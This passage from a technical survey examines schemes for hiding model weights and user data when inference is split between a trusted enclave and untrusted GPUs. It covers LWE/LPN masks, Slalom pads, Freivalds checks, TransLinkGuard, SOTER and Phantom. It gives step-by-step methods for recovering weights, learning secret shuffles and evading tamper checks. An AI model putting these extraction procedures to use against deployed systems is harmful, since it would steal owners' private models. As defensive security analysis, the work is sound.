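| Small errors | The fine-tuning difference $W_{\text{pre}} - W$ |
| Published results | Public checkpoint $W_{\text{pre}}$ |

They then rounded the matrices to whole numbers and concluded that recovering the weights is as hard as LWE. To support this, they compared the fine-tuning difference with the kind of error used in LWE, through histograms, its standard deviation and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions.

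The most basic flaw Liu and colleagues found is that the security argument runs in the wrong direction. Writing ArrowCloak as an LWE problem shows at best that someone who could solve LWE could also break ArrowCloak. The designers needed to show the converse, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. For example, any ordinary system of linear equations is also an LWE problem in which every error is zero, yet it is easy to solve.

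The rounding also breaks the equation. To turn real numbers into integers, Wang and colleagues multiply each matrix by the same large factor and round. Suppose the factor is 100 and the original relation is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. The rounded numbers are 50, 30 and 15, but $50 \times 30$ is 1,500, which is 100 times too large. Wrapping around at the modulus doesn't remove the extra factor. A valid version would need a step that rescales the product and a bound on the rounding errors this step adds, both of which are missing from the published argument.

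Finally, the matrices don't have the distributions that LWE requires. In LWE, the public coefficients are uniformly random and the errors are independent of them. Independence matters because even a perfectly Gaussian error hides nothing if the adversary can work it out from the public coefficients. In ArrowCloak, the exposed weights and the fine-tuning difference both depend on the private weights, and $T^{-1}$ has a special structure. Wang and colleagues couldn't detect this because they tested the fine-tuning difference alone.

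As Liu and colleagues point out, a failed proof doesn't mean that a scheme is easy to break. The ArrowRevelio attack showed that ArrowCloak is easy to break. The attack works because the fine-tuning difference is small, whatever its exact distribution, so an exactly Gaussian difference would be no safer. Chiang, Zingg, Kostiainen and Capkun also criticised the proof, in an appendix to their July 2026 paper on a system called MOSAIC. According to Liu and colleagues, the appendix identifies a flaw in the LWE argument but doesn't test whether an adversary could recover the weights.

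### A dense mask with a shortcut

A mask with a real security reduction has to look random to everyone except the TEE. Cryptographers call such a matrix a trapdoored matrix. *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (2026) defines it as an $n \times n$ matrix that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish from a random one, but that the key holder can multiply by a vector in far fewer than $n^2$ operations, ideally a small multiple of $n$.

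Let $R$ be such a matrix, and let the TEE release $\widetilde{W} = W + R$ with wrapping at $Q$. If a program could tell $W + R$ from random numbers, anyone could test whether a matrix $Z$ was trapdoored or truly random by adding $W$ to it and running the program. If $Z$ were truly random, $W + Z$ would be too, because shifting a random position on a clock face gives another random position. The program's answer would therefore reveal which kind of matrix $Z$ was, which is assumed to be infeasible. Breaking the mask would thus break the assumption for any $W$, so the public checkpoint doesn't help the adversary.

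LWE suggests a way to build the mask. The TEE draws two random matrices $A$ and $B$ with $r$ columns each and a matrix of errors $E$, and sets

$$R = AB^{\top} + E \pmod Q.$$

Each column of $R$ is then a set of LWE samples, with a row of $B$ as the secret. The TEE removes $AB^{\top}$ as it would any low-rank mask. It cannot quickly remove $E$, because every entry contains an error, so the errors stay in the output as noise.

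In a related problem, Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), errors are rare instead of small. Most equations are exactly right, and the others contain an arbitrary error. $E$ is then a sparse matrix, which the TEE can remove exactly, leaving no noise.

This LPN mask is the sum of a low-rank mask and a sparse mask, the same form that Collapse removes, but its rank is in the hundreds, its sparse part alters at least a tenth of the entries in the examples below, and its numbers wrap around, so 16 and 0 are neighbours. ArrowRevelio looks for an unusually strong direction, but strength has no useful meaning when numbers wrap around. Collapse counts independent directions, which still works with wrapping, but errors in so many entries would spoil its counts.

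### How much arithmetic the shortcut saves

The rank $r$ and the share $\rho$ of entries that contain errors have to be high enough to stop a simple attack. The adversary picks $r$ equations from one column, assumes that none of them contains an error, solves for the secret and checks it against the rest. Each attempt succeeds with probability $(1-\rho)^r$, which is 98% for a rank of 2 and errors in 1% of the entries. Cryptographers usually want this probability to be around one in $2^{128}$, which would take a rank of more than 8,800 at the same error rate.

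For a square matrix of width $n$, the TEE does a share $2r/n + \rho$ of the layer's original arithmetic. The next table shows roughly the lowest share that keeps this one attack's chance of success below one in $2^{128}$. The last column gives the share for an LWE mask of rank 2,048. *CipherGenome* (2026) uses this secret length in a structured variant of LWE that hides the inputs of a genomic model with public weights.

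| Width | LPN: rank | LPN: entries with errors | LPN: TEE's share of the arithmetic | LWE: TEE's share at rank 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 128 | 50% | 83% | 533% |
| 4,096 | 398 | 20% | 39% | 100% |
| 8,192 | 546 | 15% | 28% | 50% |
| 16,384 | 842 | 10% | 20% | 25% |

These are rough figures for the simplest constructions. Better attacks would require larger masks, while structured variants of both problems can reduce the arithmetic. Still, the rank of an LWE or LPN mask depends mainly on how hard the problem has to be, so the saving grows with the width, unlike with an ordinary low-rank mask.

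### What the work on trapdoored matrices covers

Two groups introduced these matrices in 2025 for purposes other than disguising models on untrusted GPUs. According to *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025), Vaikuntanathan and Zamir use them to speed up algorithms that multiply by random matrices, including one for classification. Braverman and Newman, in *Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices* (2025), use them to let a weak computer hand a calculation on private data to a strong one.

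Braverman and Newman's scheme can hide both the matrix and the vector, which is what a TEE needs if it wants to protect the weights and the data together. For a private input $x$ with a mask $z$, the GPU computes

$$(x+z)(W+R) = xW + zW + (x+z)R,$$

and the TEE subtracts the last two terms. A case with single numbers and $Q = 17$ shows the steps. Let the weight be 5 with mask 9, and the input 3 with mask 6. The GPU sees 14 and 9, multiplies them and returns 126, which wraps to 7. The TEE subtracts $9 \times 9 = 81$ and $6 \times 5 = 30$, each of which wraps to 13. It gets $7 - 13 - 13 = -19$, which wraps to 15, the correct product.

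With single numbers, the TEE has done two multiplications to avoid one. With matrices, it can compute $(x+z)R$ quickly because $R$ is trapdoored, but $zW$ is a full product unless $z$ also has a special structure. Braverman and Newman therefore have the TEE prepare many masks at once. It generates a trapdoored matrix, multiplies $W$ by it, stores the results and uses one vector of the matrix for each input. The TEE then does little computation per input on average, but it needs a lot of storage.

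The fastest versions rest on conjectures. Braverman and Newman note that several families of structured matrices allow multiplication in nearly linear time, and that combinations of them could plausibly look random. They therefore conjecture that there are trapdoored matrices that allow multiplication in nearly linear time. They also acknowledge that some of their assumptions are stronger than those of earlier work.

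*Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* describes a newer candidate built from transvections, which are elementary steps such as adding a multiple of one coordinate to another. The construction resembles repeatedly mixing pairs of columns, but uses modular arithmetic. Multiplying by the inverse is as fast as multiplying by the matrix, which is not true of earlier candidates based on LPN and error-correcting codes. Its security is again a conjecture, and the paper presents the matrix as a good candidate if a short sequence of steps looks random.

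### MOSAIC

MOSAIC applies LWE and LPN to a large language model. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a rival system, gives the best available account of MOSAIC's performance. MOSAIC is meant for data centres, where a trusted GPU passes most of its work over a fast link to untrusted GPUs, and it hides both the user's input and the model from them. The trusted GPU's work per product grows only in proportion to the lengths of the input and the output, and it generates the masks while it processes the request.

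Maverick hides the input but assumes the weights are public, so it can't replace MOSAIC for an owner with a private model. Comparing the two still gives an idea of how much overhead hiding the model adds. Merbaum and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B on NVIDIA H200 GPUs.

| | MOSAIC | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the input | yes | yes |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |
| Checks the GPUs' results | no | yes |
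| Adds noise to the output | yes | no |
| Untrusted GPUs used | 3 | 1 |
| Trusted side's time per generated token | 43 ms | 19–27 ms |
| Speed of generation | baseline | 10–12 times faster |
| Speed of reading the prompt | baseline | 2.6–4.8 times faster |

Maverick prepares its masks in advance and its times exclude that work, while MOSAIC's times include mask preparation. From these figures, MOSAIC appears to need at least 190 milliseconds per token, or at most about five tokens a second, because Maverick can't be faster than its own trusted side. MOSAIC's trusted side accounts for less than a quarter of that time. Most of the rest presumably goes to the untrusted GPUs and the transfers.

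The noise comes from LWE itself. Merbaum and colleagues report that MOSAIC adds Gaussian noise to the calculation and therefore has a small chance of a wrong result. In a simple LWE mask, the output contains $XE$ as well as $XW$, so the relative error is roughly the size of the LWE errors divided by the size of the weights. If a typical weight is 30 after rounding and a typical LWE error is 3, the output is off by about 10%. Multiplying the weights by 256 before adding the mask lowers this to 0.04%, but every number then needs eight more bits.

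According to a short notice on the news site of zkSecurity, a security company, MOSAIC's accuracy is close to that of ordinary 16-bit inference. The notice cites a comparison on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A commenter there objects that one benchmark can't show how the noise builds up over long outputs.

### Whole numbers instead of floating point

GPUs normally run language models in floating point, which stores each number with a limited number of significant digits. A mask can't hide a weight perfectly in this format. If the TEE adds a random number between 0 and 100 to a weight between 0 and 10, a masked value of 108 reveals that the weight is at least 8. A much larger mask makes such cases rarer but loses some of the weight's digits to rounding. With whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, every masked value is equally likely whatever the weight is, and the TEE can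 remove the mask exactly.

The model therefore has to run on whole numbers, at least in its linear layers. Maverick rounds the weights and inputs and uses a 31-bit modulus. The true result must never wrap around the modulus, or the TEE would misread it. With eight-bit numbers and a width of 8,192, the largest possible result is $127 \times 127 \times 8{,}192$, about 132 million, which fits easily. The trusted side returns to floating point between layers, so the numbers don't grow from one layer to the next. Exact masks lose little accuracy to this rounding. Merbaum and colleagues found that it changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4.

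Speed is a larger problem, because GPUs have fast circuits for eight-bit integers but not for 32-bit ones. *CipherGenome* splits large numbers into eight-bit pieces, multiplies the pieces and combines the results, skipping pairs that only affect digits beyond the modulus. This takes five eight-bit matrix products for eight-bit weights with a 40-bit modulus, and eleven for 16-bit weights with a 48-bit modulus. Those weights can stay small because they are public and need no mask. Masked weights are as large as the modulus, so multiplying them by masked inputs in the same way would take ten eight-bit products even with a 32-bit modulus.

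### Memory and repeated use

Masked weights also take up more space. At four bytes each, the weights of Qwen2.5-72B fill about 290 gigabytes, twice as much as in the usual 16-bit format. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two could not hold the masked weights, which may be why MOSAIC used three. The GPUs also have to read all of these weights for every step of text generation.

The TEE's storage is a harder limit on ordinary devices. For a model with seven billion weights and a width of 4,096, the LPN masks in the table above come to about 2.8 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes, far more than the TEE on an edge device can hold. The TEE could regenerate them from a random seed instead, but it would have to do so for every token. Maverick also has to store precomputed products for every weight matrix. Merbaum and colleagues call this storage a key bottleneck and say that MOSAIC needs substantially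 less.

Changing the keys is much safer with these masks than with the lightweight ones. With independent trapdoored masks, every view looks like a separate random matrix, so neither frequent key changes nor customers comparing their copies would reveal the weights. The owner can also use the same mask for every inference, because the masked weights don't change. But each matrix and each new version of the model needs its own mask. If the owner fine-tuned the model and released the new weights under the old mask, subtracting one release from the other would reveal exactly how the weights changed.

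The masks on the inputs must be new every time, as the attack by Saini and colleagues showed. Masks based on LPN can be new for every input without a truly random vector each time. Merbaum and colleagues note that seeing $q$ inputs masked with their method gives an adversary at most $q$ times the advantage of seeing one, so a negligible advantage stays negligible over any realistic number of queries.

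## Masking the data that crosses between the TEE and the GPU

An adversary who sees enough of a layer's true inputs and outputs can calculate its weights, however well the owner has disguised them. The TEE therefore masks the data it exchanges with the GPU, usually by adding a list of random numbers called a pad. Using a new pad for every input hides the data completely, but working out how to remove each pad takes as much arithmetic as the layer itself. Building the pads from a small stored set reduces this arithmetic, but in February 2026 Saini and colleagues showed that it lets an adversary recover all of a model's weights without a public checkpoint.

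### Solving for the weights

Suppose an adversary sees a layer turn the token $(1,2)$ into $(3,9)$ and the token $(1,1)$ into $(3,5)$. Subtracting the second pair from the first shows that $(0,1)$ would give $(0,4)$, which is the second row of $W$. Subtracting that row from $(3,5)$ leaves the first row, $(3,1)$. In matrix form,

$$W = X^{-1}Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 9 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

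At width 768, the adversary needs 768 linearly independent tokens, which a few pages of text can supply. The adversary can average out rounding errors by using more tokens and a least-squares fit. Applying ReLU before releasing the output doesn't help much, because every positive output still gives one exact equation. If half the outputs are positive, the adversary needs about twice as many tokens.

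SOTER seems to be open to this attack because it masks the data only with secret scales. If the TEE keeps one linear layer and the GPU runs its neighbours, the adversary sees the layer's input as $\mu_1 X$ and its output as $\mu_2 XW$. Solving for the weights gives $(\mu_2/\mu_1)W$, the withheld matrix multiplied by a single unknown number. For a matrix of size $n$, SOTER changes the scales after $n^2$ inferences, but $n$ independent inputs are enough to solve for the weights.

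When the TEE runs several layers in a row, the adversary can't solve for the weights so directly. But *TBNet* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2024) points out that the adversary can still record the inputs and outputs of those layers and train substitutes to reproduce them. TBNet's design sends data only into the TEE. The ordinary processor runs one branch of the network and passes its results to a second branch in the TEE, which returns only the final answer. This removes the leak, but the TEE has to run a whole branch. On a Raspberry Pi, TBNet was at most 1.22 times faster than running the original model in the TEE. If the GPU is to do most of the computation, data has to travel in both directions, so the system has to mask that data.

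### Slalom's one-time pad

The usual mask comes from Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, who wanted to protect a user's data on a cloud server. Before any input arrives, the TEE draws a random pad $r$ for each linear layer and computes its effect, $u = rW$. When the input $x$ arrives, the TEE sends $x + r$ to the GPU and subtracts $u$ from the result:

$$(x+r)W - u = xW + rW - rW = xW.$$

All the numbers are integers that wrap around at a prime, which is 17 in this example. With the weights above, the effect of the pad $(9,12)$ is $(27,57)$, which wraps to $(10,6)$. For the input $(1,2)$, the GPU receives $(10,14)$ and returns $(30,66)$, which wraps to $(13,15)$. The TEE subtracts $(10,6)$ and gets $(3,9)$.

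Since every pad is equally likely, the masked input $(10,14)$ could have come from any input. This holds only if the TEE uses each pad once. If it masked two inputs with the same pad, the GPU could compute the difference between them.

Like a dense mask on the weights, the pad doesn't reduce the total arithmetic, but the TEE can compute the pad's effect in advance, when it is idle. Tramèr and Boneh suggest the method for data that arrives irregularly but needs fast processing. The TEE can regenerate the pads from a short random seed, but it has to keep their effects, which Slalom stores encrypted in ordinary memory or on disk. The linear layers of VGG16, an image network, produce 13.6 million numbers per image, so at four bytes each, the effects take about 54 megabytes per image.

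### Freivalds' test

A dishonest GPU could return a wrong product, so Slalom also checks the results with an algorithm that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The TEE draws a random vector $s$, computes $Ws$ in advance and keeps both secret. For an input $x$ and a claimed output $y$, it checks whether

$$y \cdot s = x \cdot (Ws).$$

With the same weights and $s = (2,5)$, the vector $Ws$ is $(11,20)$. For the input $(1,2)$, the right-hand side is $11 + 40 = 51$. The correct output $(3,9)$ gives $6 + 45 = 51$ and passes, while $(4,9)$ gives 53 and fails. The wrong output $(8,7)$ would pass, but the adversary would have to know $s$ to choose it.

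If the TEE draws each entry of $s$ from a set of $N$ numbers, a wrong result passes the check with probability at most $1/N$. The check takes one multiplication for each number that enters or leaves the layer. At width 768, that is about 0.3% of the layer's own arithmetic. Slalom checks every layer twice and draws the entries of $s$ from about a million numbers, so a GPU that returns wrong results for a 50-layer network has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of passing every check. Because $s$ never leaves the TEE, the TEE can reuse it for later inputs.

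Tramèr and Boneh compared Slalom with running the whole network in Intel SGX. The "fused" MobileNet is a version of a small image network without some of its activation functions.

| Network | Speed-up with checks only | With pads only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 times | 13.0 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet (fused) | 6.4 times | 5.0 times | 4.1 times |

These figures exclude the work done in advance. An unprotected GPU was more than 50 times faster than SGX, so even the best of these results is much slower than running without protection. Rounding to integers reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

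Slalom does not try to hide the weights, because in its main setting the server owns the model and only the user's data is secret. Other systems still use the pad to protect user data. For example, *SpliTEE* (2026) adds noise to a language model's data before sending it to the GPU and removes the noise in the TEE, because earlier attacks had reconstructed whole sentences from such data.

Weight obfuscation schemes adopted the pad for a different reason. On a user's own device, the adversary may well know the model's input, but the pad stops them from collecting pairs of true inputs and outputs for layers inside the network. They see only a random vector and its product with the exposed weights. They could generate such a pair themselves, so the masked traffic gives them no new information.

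### TransLinkGuard's pad and shuffle

TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights of a transformer, and the TEE has to shuffle the data to match without revealing the order. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, do this in the second half of each block's feed-forward layer:

1. The GPU computes the first half and gets a result $a$, in its normal order and without a mask.
2. The TEE adds a pad $m$, shuffles the sum with a secret order $\rho$ and sends back $(a+m)\rho$.
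3. The GPU multiplies this by the shuffled matrix $\rho^{\top}W_b$. The two shuffles cancel, which leaves $aW_b + mW_b$.
4. The TEE subtracts $mW_b$, adds the data that bypassed the feed-forward layer, normalises the sum and puts it in the order that the next block needs.

The pad and the shuffle keep each other secret. Without the pad, the adversary could match the numbers in $a$ with those in $a\rho$ and recover the order. Without the shuffle, they could subtract $a$ from $a+m$ to get the pad.

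Li and colleagues also tested an adversary who copies the rest of the model and trains a substitute for the TEE's step, consisting of a new $W_b$ and normalisation layer, on labelled examples. For RoBERTa on SST-2, the copy scored 78.1%, compared with 75.8% for the black-box baseline and 94.0% for the unprotected model. For LLaMA2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three figures were 5.3%, 1.0% and 42.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to the size of the missing matrices, which hold about a third of the network's parameters. But the adversary trained those matrices from scratch, although a public checkpoint would have supplied nearly correct values.

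Li and colleagues report that the TEE does less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic, but this count omits the products $mW_b$, which the owner or the TEE computes in advance. If every token gets a new pad, computing these products takes about a third of the network's arithmetic.

### Pads from a small stored set

The shortcut is to prepare only $K$ random vectors $n_1, \dots, n_K$ and their effects $n_iW_b$. For each token, the TEE draws random coefficients $\alpha_i$ and combines the stored vectors and effects in the same proportions:

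$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i n_i, \qquad mW_b = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\,(n_iW_b).$$

Every pad is new, and the TEE never has to multiply by $W_b$. Saini and colleagues measured the difference for LLaMA-3 8B on a server with Intel SGX. With a 128-token prompt, the first word appeared after 3.6 seconds with stored vectors and after 187 seconds when the TEE computed each pad's effect from scratch. With eight requests at once, the system generated 18.6 tokens a second with stored vectors and 0.5 without them.

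Li and colleagues don't propose this shortcut. Saini and colleagues argue that a system like TransLinkGuard would need it to run large language models, and they attacked a simulated version that uses it. Their result applies to TransLinkGuard only if someone deploys it with the shortcut. SOTER's published design does use a stored set, but to check the GPU's work rather than to hide data.

The scheme is flawed because all the pads lie in the space spanned by the $K$ stored vectors. In LLaMA-3 8B, the masked data has 14,336 dimensions, and with $K = 10$ the pads cover only ten of them, leaving the other 14,326 exposed.

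A case with three numbers and one stored vector, $(1,2,3)$, shows how an adversary uses this. The secret order moves the first number to the second place, the second to the third and the third to the first. The adversary controls the GPU, so they can hand the TEE zeros instead of the true result $a$. They get back a shuffled pad, such as $(9,3,6)$, and learn that every shuffled pad is a multiple of $(3,1,2)$. Next they hand over $(1,0,0)$ and get $(6,3,4)$. The 1 must be in one of three places:

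| Assumed place of the 1 | What remains | Multiple of (3, 1, 2)? |
|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 3, 4) | no |
| Second | (6, 2, 4) | yes |
| Third | (6, 3, 3) | no |

So the order moves the first number to the second place. Repeating this with $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ reveals the rest.

### From one order to the whole model

The full attack works the same way. The adversary sends zeros slightly more than $K$ times to collect enough pads to find the space they span, then builds a filter that removes everything in that space. They then send one vector for each dimension, with a 1 in that dimension and zeros elsewhere, and filter the replies to see where the 1 went. If they don't know $K$, they can count the independent pads they have seen, since the count stops growing at $K$.

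The adversary can use this order to recover the second feed-forward matrix. A similar procedure on the TEE's last step gives the order for the next block, which lets them recover that block's attention matrices and first feed-forward layer. For the first block, they read the order from the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. They work through the model block by block until they have all the weights.

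| Model | Dimensions of the masked data | Queries per layer | Minutes per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

These times are for a single processor thread. At that speed, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours and the 126 layers of the largest model about nine days. The work is easy to divide among processors.

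The attack found the order every time once the adversary had collected $K$ independent pads, and failed with fewer. The recovered LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected system, because it no longer needed the TEE.

The adversary needs no public checkpoint or labelled data, so the attack, unlike ArrowMatch, also works on models trained from scratch. It recovers the weights exactly because it solves equations instead of comparing directions as ArrowMatch does.

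Saini and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the stored set. In the first, the TEE combines a random selection of the stored vectors each time. The pads still lie in the same space, so the adversary only has to collect more of them. In the second, the TEE stores more vectors, but the attack still succeeded every time, and its running time grew in proportion to $K$. A TEE with 128 megabytes of memory can hold at most 56 stored vectors per layer of LLaMA-3 8B, and that would leave no memory for its other work.

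More memory wouldn't solve the problem. Combining $K$ vectors and their effects takes $K \times (14{,}336 + 4{,}096)$ multiplications per token for this model. At about $K = 3{,}186$, that is as many as the full product takes, and the pads still cover only 22% of the dimensions.

Saini and colleagues mention, but do not test, the idea that a TEE could watch for suspicious inputs such as repeated zeros. This would probably not help, because the adversary can get the same information from ordinary text. The TEE's masking step is linear, so the adversary can add up several masked results in proportions that make the true inputs cancel, leaving only a combination of pads, as if they had sent zeros. Other proportions make the inputs add up to a single 1. An adversary who follows the protocol and records at least 14,346 sufficiently varied tokens should therefore be able to find the same order.

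### When the GPU's owner breaks the protocol

The person who controls the GPU can also return false results, perhaps as sabotage. Shen and colleagues give the examples of a competitor who wants to ruin a supplier's reputation and an attacker who makes a car's obstacle detector give wrong answers. SOTER hides test inputs among the real ones to detect false results.

Before deployment, SOTER's TEE prepares ten random inputs for each operator on the GPU and computes the correct outputs. Whenever it sends real data, it also sends a new test input made by combining some of the stored inputs. It computes the expected output by combining the corresponding stored outputs in the same way. If the GPU returns a different output, the TEE stops the inference and disguises the weights again with new scales. SOTER also keeps the first two operators in the TEE so that the adversary can't recognise the real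 input of the first GPU operator. On VGG19 and a transformer, the checks took about a tenth of the running time.

Shen and colleagues report that SOTER detects tampering within ten tests with 99.9% probability. This is the expected figure if the adversary has to guess each time which of two inputs is the test, since $1 - 2^{-10} \approx 99.9\%$. But the adversary doesn't have to guess, because all the test inputs for an operator lie in the same ten-dimensional space, while real data varies in many more directions.

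To find that space, the adversary records two separate batches of twelve inferences, with one real and one test vector per inference. The vectors in each batch span 22 dimensions, twelve from the real data and ten from the tests. The real data differs between the batches, so the two spaces overlap only in the ten test dimensions. The adversary can then check every new vector, answering correctly if it lies in the overlap and tampering with the result if it doesn't. In Saini and colleagues' simulations, which drew the real data from a normal distribution, this distinguished tests from real data every time. Data from an actual network would share some directions between batches, which would enlarge the overlap, but few real inputs would lie entirely inside it.

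According to Saini and colleagues, TSQP checks the GPU in the same way and has the same weakness. Freivalds' test avoids this weakness because the GPU never receives anything identifiable as a test. It also takes no more multiplications than SOTER needs to rescale one stored input and its output, and SOTER usually combines several such pairs.

An adversary can also learn the weights by returning wrong results, and TransLinkGuard's equations suggest that this would work even if every pad were new. Suppose the GPU adds a very large number to the second entry of the correct product in step 3. The TEE subtracts the pad's effect, which leaves the extra number in place, then shuffles the result into the next block's order and returns it without a pad. If the largest number is now in the seventh place, the shuffle moved the second entry there. Repeating this for every entry gives the whole order,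 and with it the next block's attention weights.

Freivalds' test would catch the false product. But the TEE also accepts the data that bypassed the feed-forward layer, and the adversary could add the large number there instead. The TEE would have to check everything it accepts from the GPU, including the results of the attention step, or mask its own output as well.

### The price of fresh pads

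Using a truly random pad each time solves the problem against an adversary who follows the protocol. The table compares the stored set with the ways to do this, for the one masked matrix in each layer of LLaMA-3 8B.

| How the TEE gets the pad's effect | Memory or storage per layer | TEE's computing time per layer and token | Secure against reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines ten stored vectors | 0.7 MB | 0.23 ms | no |
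| Multiplies by the matrix when needed | 224 MB | 70 ms | yes |
| Multiplies in advance and stores the result | 16 KB for every token | 70 ms beforehand | yes |
| Receives the result from the owner's server | 16 KB for every token | almost none | yes |

Server processors with several gigabytes of protected memory can hold the matrix easily, but they still need the 70 milliseconds per layer, which comes to more than two seconds per token over 32 layers. At that speed, the TEE would take about 37 minutes to prepare pads for 1,000 tokens in advance, and the pads would fill half a gigabyte.

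The owner's server could compute the effects much faster on its own GPUs. Saini and colleagues mention this as a possible fix, but the device would then depend on a network connection, which local deployment is often meant to avoid. At 18.6 tokens per second, the server would have to send about 10 megabytes per second. The server could instead deliver the pads in advance with the model, but pads for a million tokens would take up more than 500 gigabytes.

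These figures are for a design that masks one matrix per layer. If the TEE masks the input of every linear layer, LLaMA-3 8B needs about 5.5 megabytes of stored effects per token, roughly ten times as much. LPN-based pads like Maverick's avoid a separate full product for each input, but their security depends on the hardness of LPN instead of true randomness.

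## Hiding the architecture and the memory layout

Even if the owner disguises every weight and masks all the data with fresh pads, the GPU still needs the size of each matrix, the order of the operations and the location of everything in memory. These details help an adversary find the public checkpoint that most attacks start from, though they don't contain the private weights. Three designs are meant to hide some of them. Phantom adds decoy layers, TBNet gives the untrusted side a network of a different shape, and CloakLM scatters the weights across GPU memory. Each did well in its designers' tests, but none of those tests included an adversary who compares the exposed weights with a public model.

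### What sizes and order reveal

The sizes of a transformer's matrices give its width and the size of its feed-forward layers, and counting the repetitions gives the number of blocks. LLaMA-3 8B, for example, has a width of 4,096, feed-forward layers of 14,336 and 32 blocks. Few public models share these numbers, but Mistral 7B does. LLaMA-3 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries and Mistral 7B has one of 32,000, so the size of the output layer distinguishes them if that layer runs on the GPU. The number of matrices per block can also distinguish models. BERT-base and GPT-2 both have 12 blocks of width 768, but GPT-2 has four matrices per block instead of six because it merges the query, key and value matrices into one.

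An adversary can't use sizes to tell a public model from its many fine-tuned versions, or from a model that someone else trained with the same layout. But the sizes only need to narrow the candidates to a short list, because the adversary can then compare the weights and pick out the right checkpoint, as in the ArrowRevelio experiment with a wrong reference model. Zhou and colleagues' formal definition of an attack gives the adversary the architecture and the checkpoint, so the adversary doesn't have to identify either one.

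An owner could disguise the sizes of the matrices by padding them. Adding 256 random columns to a 768-column matrix makes the GPU do a third more work. But if the real columns keep their directions, the adversary can match them to public ones and discard the 256 that don't match. Padding therefore helps only if another disguise already prevents this comparison.

Earlier research on hiding architectures assumed an adversary who had to guess the architecture from side channels. *NeurObfuscator* (2021) divides what such an adversary wants into the sequence (the number and types of layers and their connections) and the dimensions (channels, kernel sizes and so on), and changes both in software. For ResNet-18, these changes increased running time by 2%, and a trained predictor's guess at the list of layers would have needed 44 edits to correct. The GPU's owner, however, can read the list of operations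 directly, so misleading them requires adding fake operations to it.

### Phantom

*Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy et al., 2025) adds decoy layers to image networks. The GPU computes both the real layers and the decoys, and the TEE uses a secret key to pick the real results. Someone who copies the network without the key also runs the decoys and gets wrong answers.

The owner builds the protected network in three steps:

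1. They look for the places where a decoy does the most lasting damage. They insert one decoy at a time, train it to make the network's errors as large as possible, and check how much accuracy an adversary could regain by fine-tuning on 10% of the training data. They keep the three places where the adversary regains least.
2. A reinforcement learning program chooses the decoys. Each place has six slots, and each slot can stay empty or hold a convolution with a kernel of size 1, 3, 5 or 7. The program earns a reward for disrupting the network and loses some of it for adding delay. It estimates the disruption from the activation patterns of an untrained network, which is much faster than training every candidate.
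3. The owner trains the chosen decoys to maximise the network's errors. The real weights stay exactly as they were.

The selector in the TEE is a simple bitwise operation. If $a$ and $b$ are two results from the GPU, and the key $k$ is either all zeros or all ones, it computes

$$(a \wedge \neg k) \vee (b \wedge k),$$

which gives $a$ for zeros and $b$ for ones. The GPU runs every path whatever the key is, so the timing and the memory accesses don't reveal the choice. The TEE also runs the activation functions and masks the data with pads, as in Slalom.

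Bai and colleagues tested AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. With the key, the models were as accurate as the originals. Without it, the version with decoys in three places scored between 9.9% and 10.9% on the ten-class datasets and between 1.0% and 1.2% on CIFAR-100, which is close to random guessing.

They then let an adversary fine-tune the copied network on 10% of the training data. Training from random weights on the same data gave an average accuracy of 51.3%, and the victim models averaged 82.6%.

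| What the adversary fine-tunes | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Public backbone (TEESlice) | 79.3% | 74.4% |
| NNSplitter's altered network | 55.4% | 80.3% |
| Phantom, decoys throughout | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Phantom, decoys in three places | 8.5% | 9.2% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training the copied network at eight learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.9 never raised accuracy above 20%. As with the older obfuscation methods, though, the copied network is just a bad starting point, and the same adversary could download a public model and train it to 79.3%. Bai and colleagues count that figure as a failure of TEESlice, but TEESlice's backbone was already public, and the result mainly reflects how much accuracy an adversary can get from 10% of the training data.

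Phantom's best-known figure, an average "attack success rate" of 6.99%, comes from the model-stealing test. The test trains a surrogate on the victim's outputs for 30,000 CIFAR-100 images, then measures the surrogate's accuracy on the victim's test images. The figure is the average accuracy over nine combinations of network and dataset. Six of these combinations have ten classes and three have 100, so random guessing would average 7%, and the surrogates did no better than chance.

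The 6.99% is surprisingly low. In the same study, networks trained from scratch on 10% of CIFAR-100, or 5,000 images, scored between 37% and 48%. For the CIFAR-100 victims, a surrogate trained on correct answers to 30,000 images from that dataset should score higher still. The answers probably came from the network without its key, or the surrogate started from the copied network with its decoys. A device's legitimate user gets correct answers and can start from any model, so the 6.99% doesn't apply to them.

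### Telling decoys from real layers

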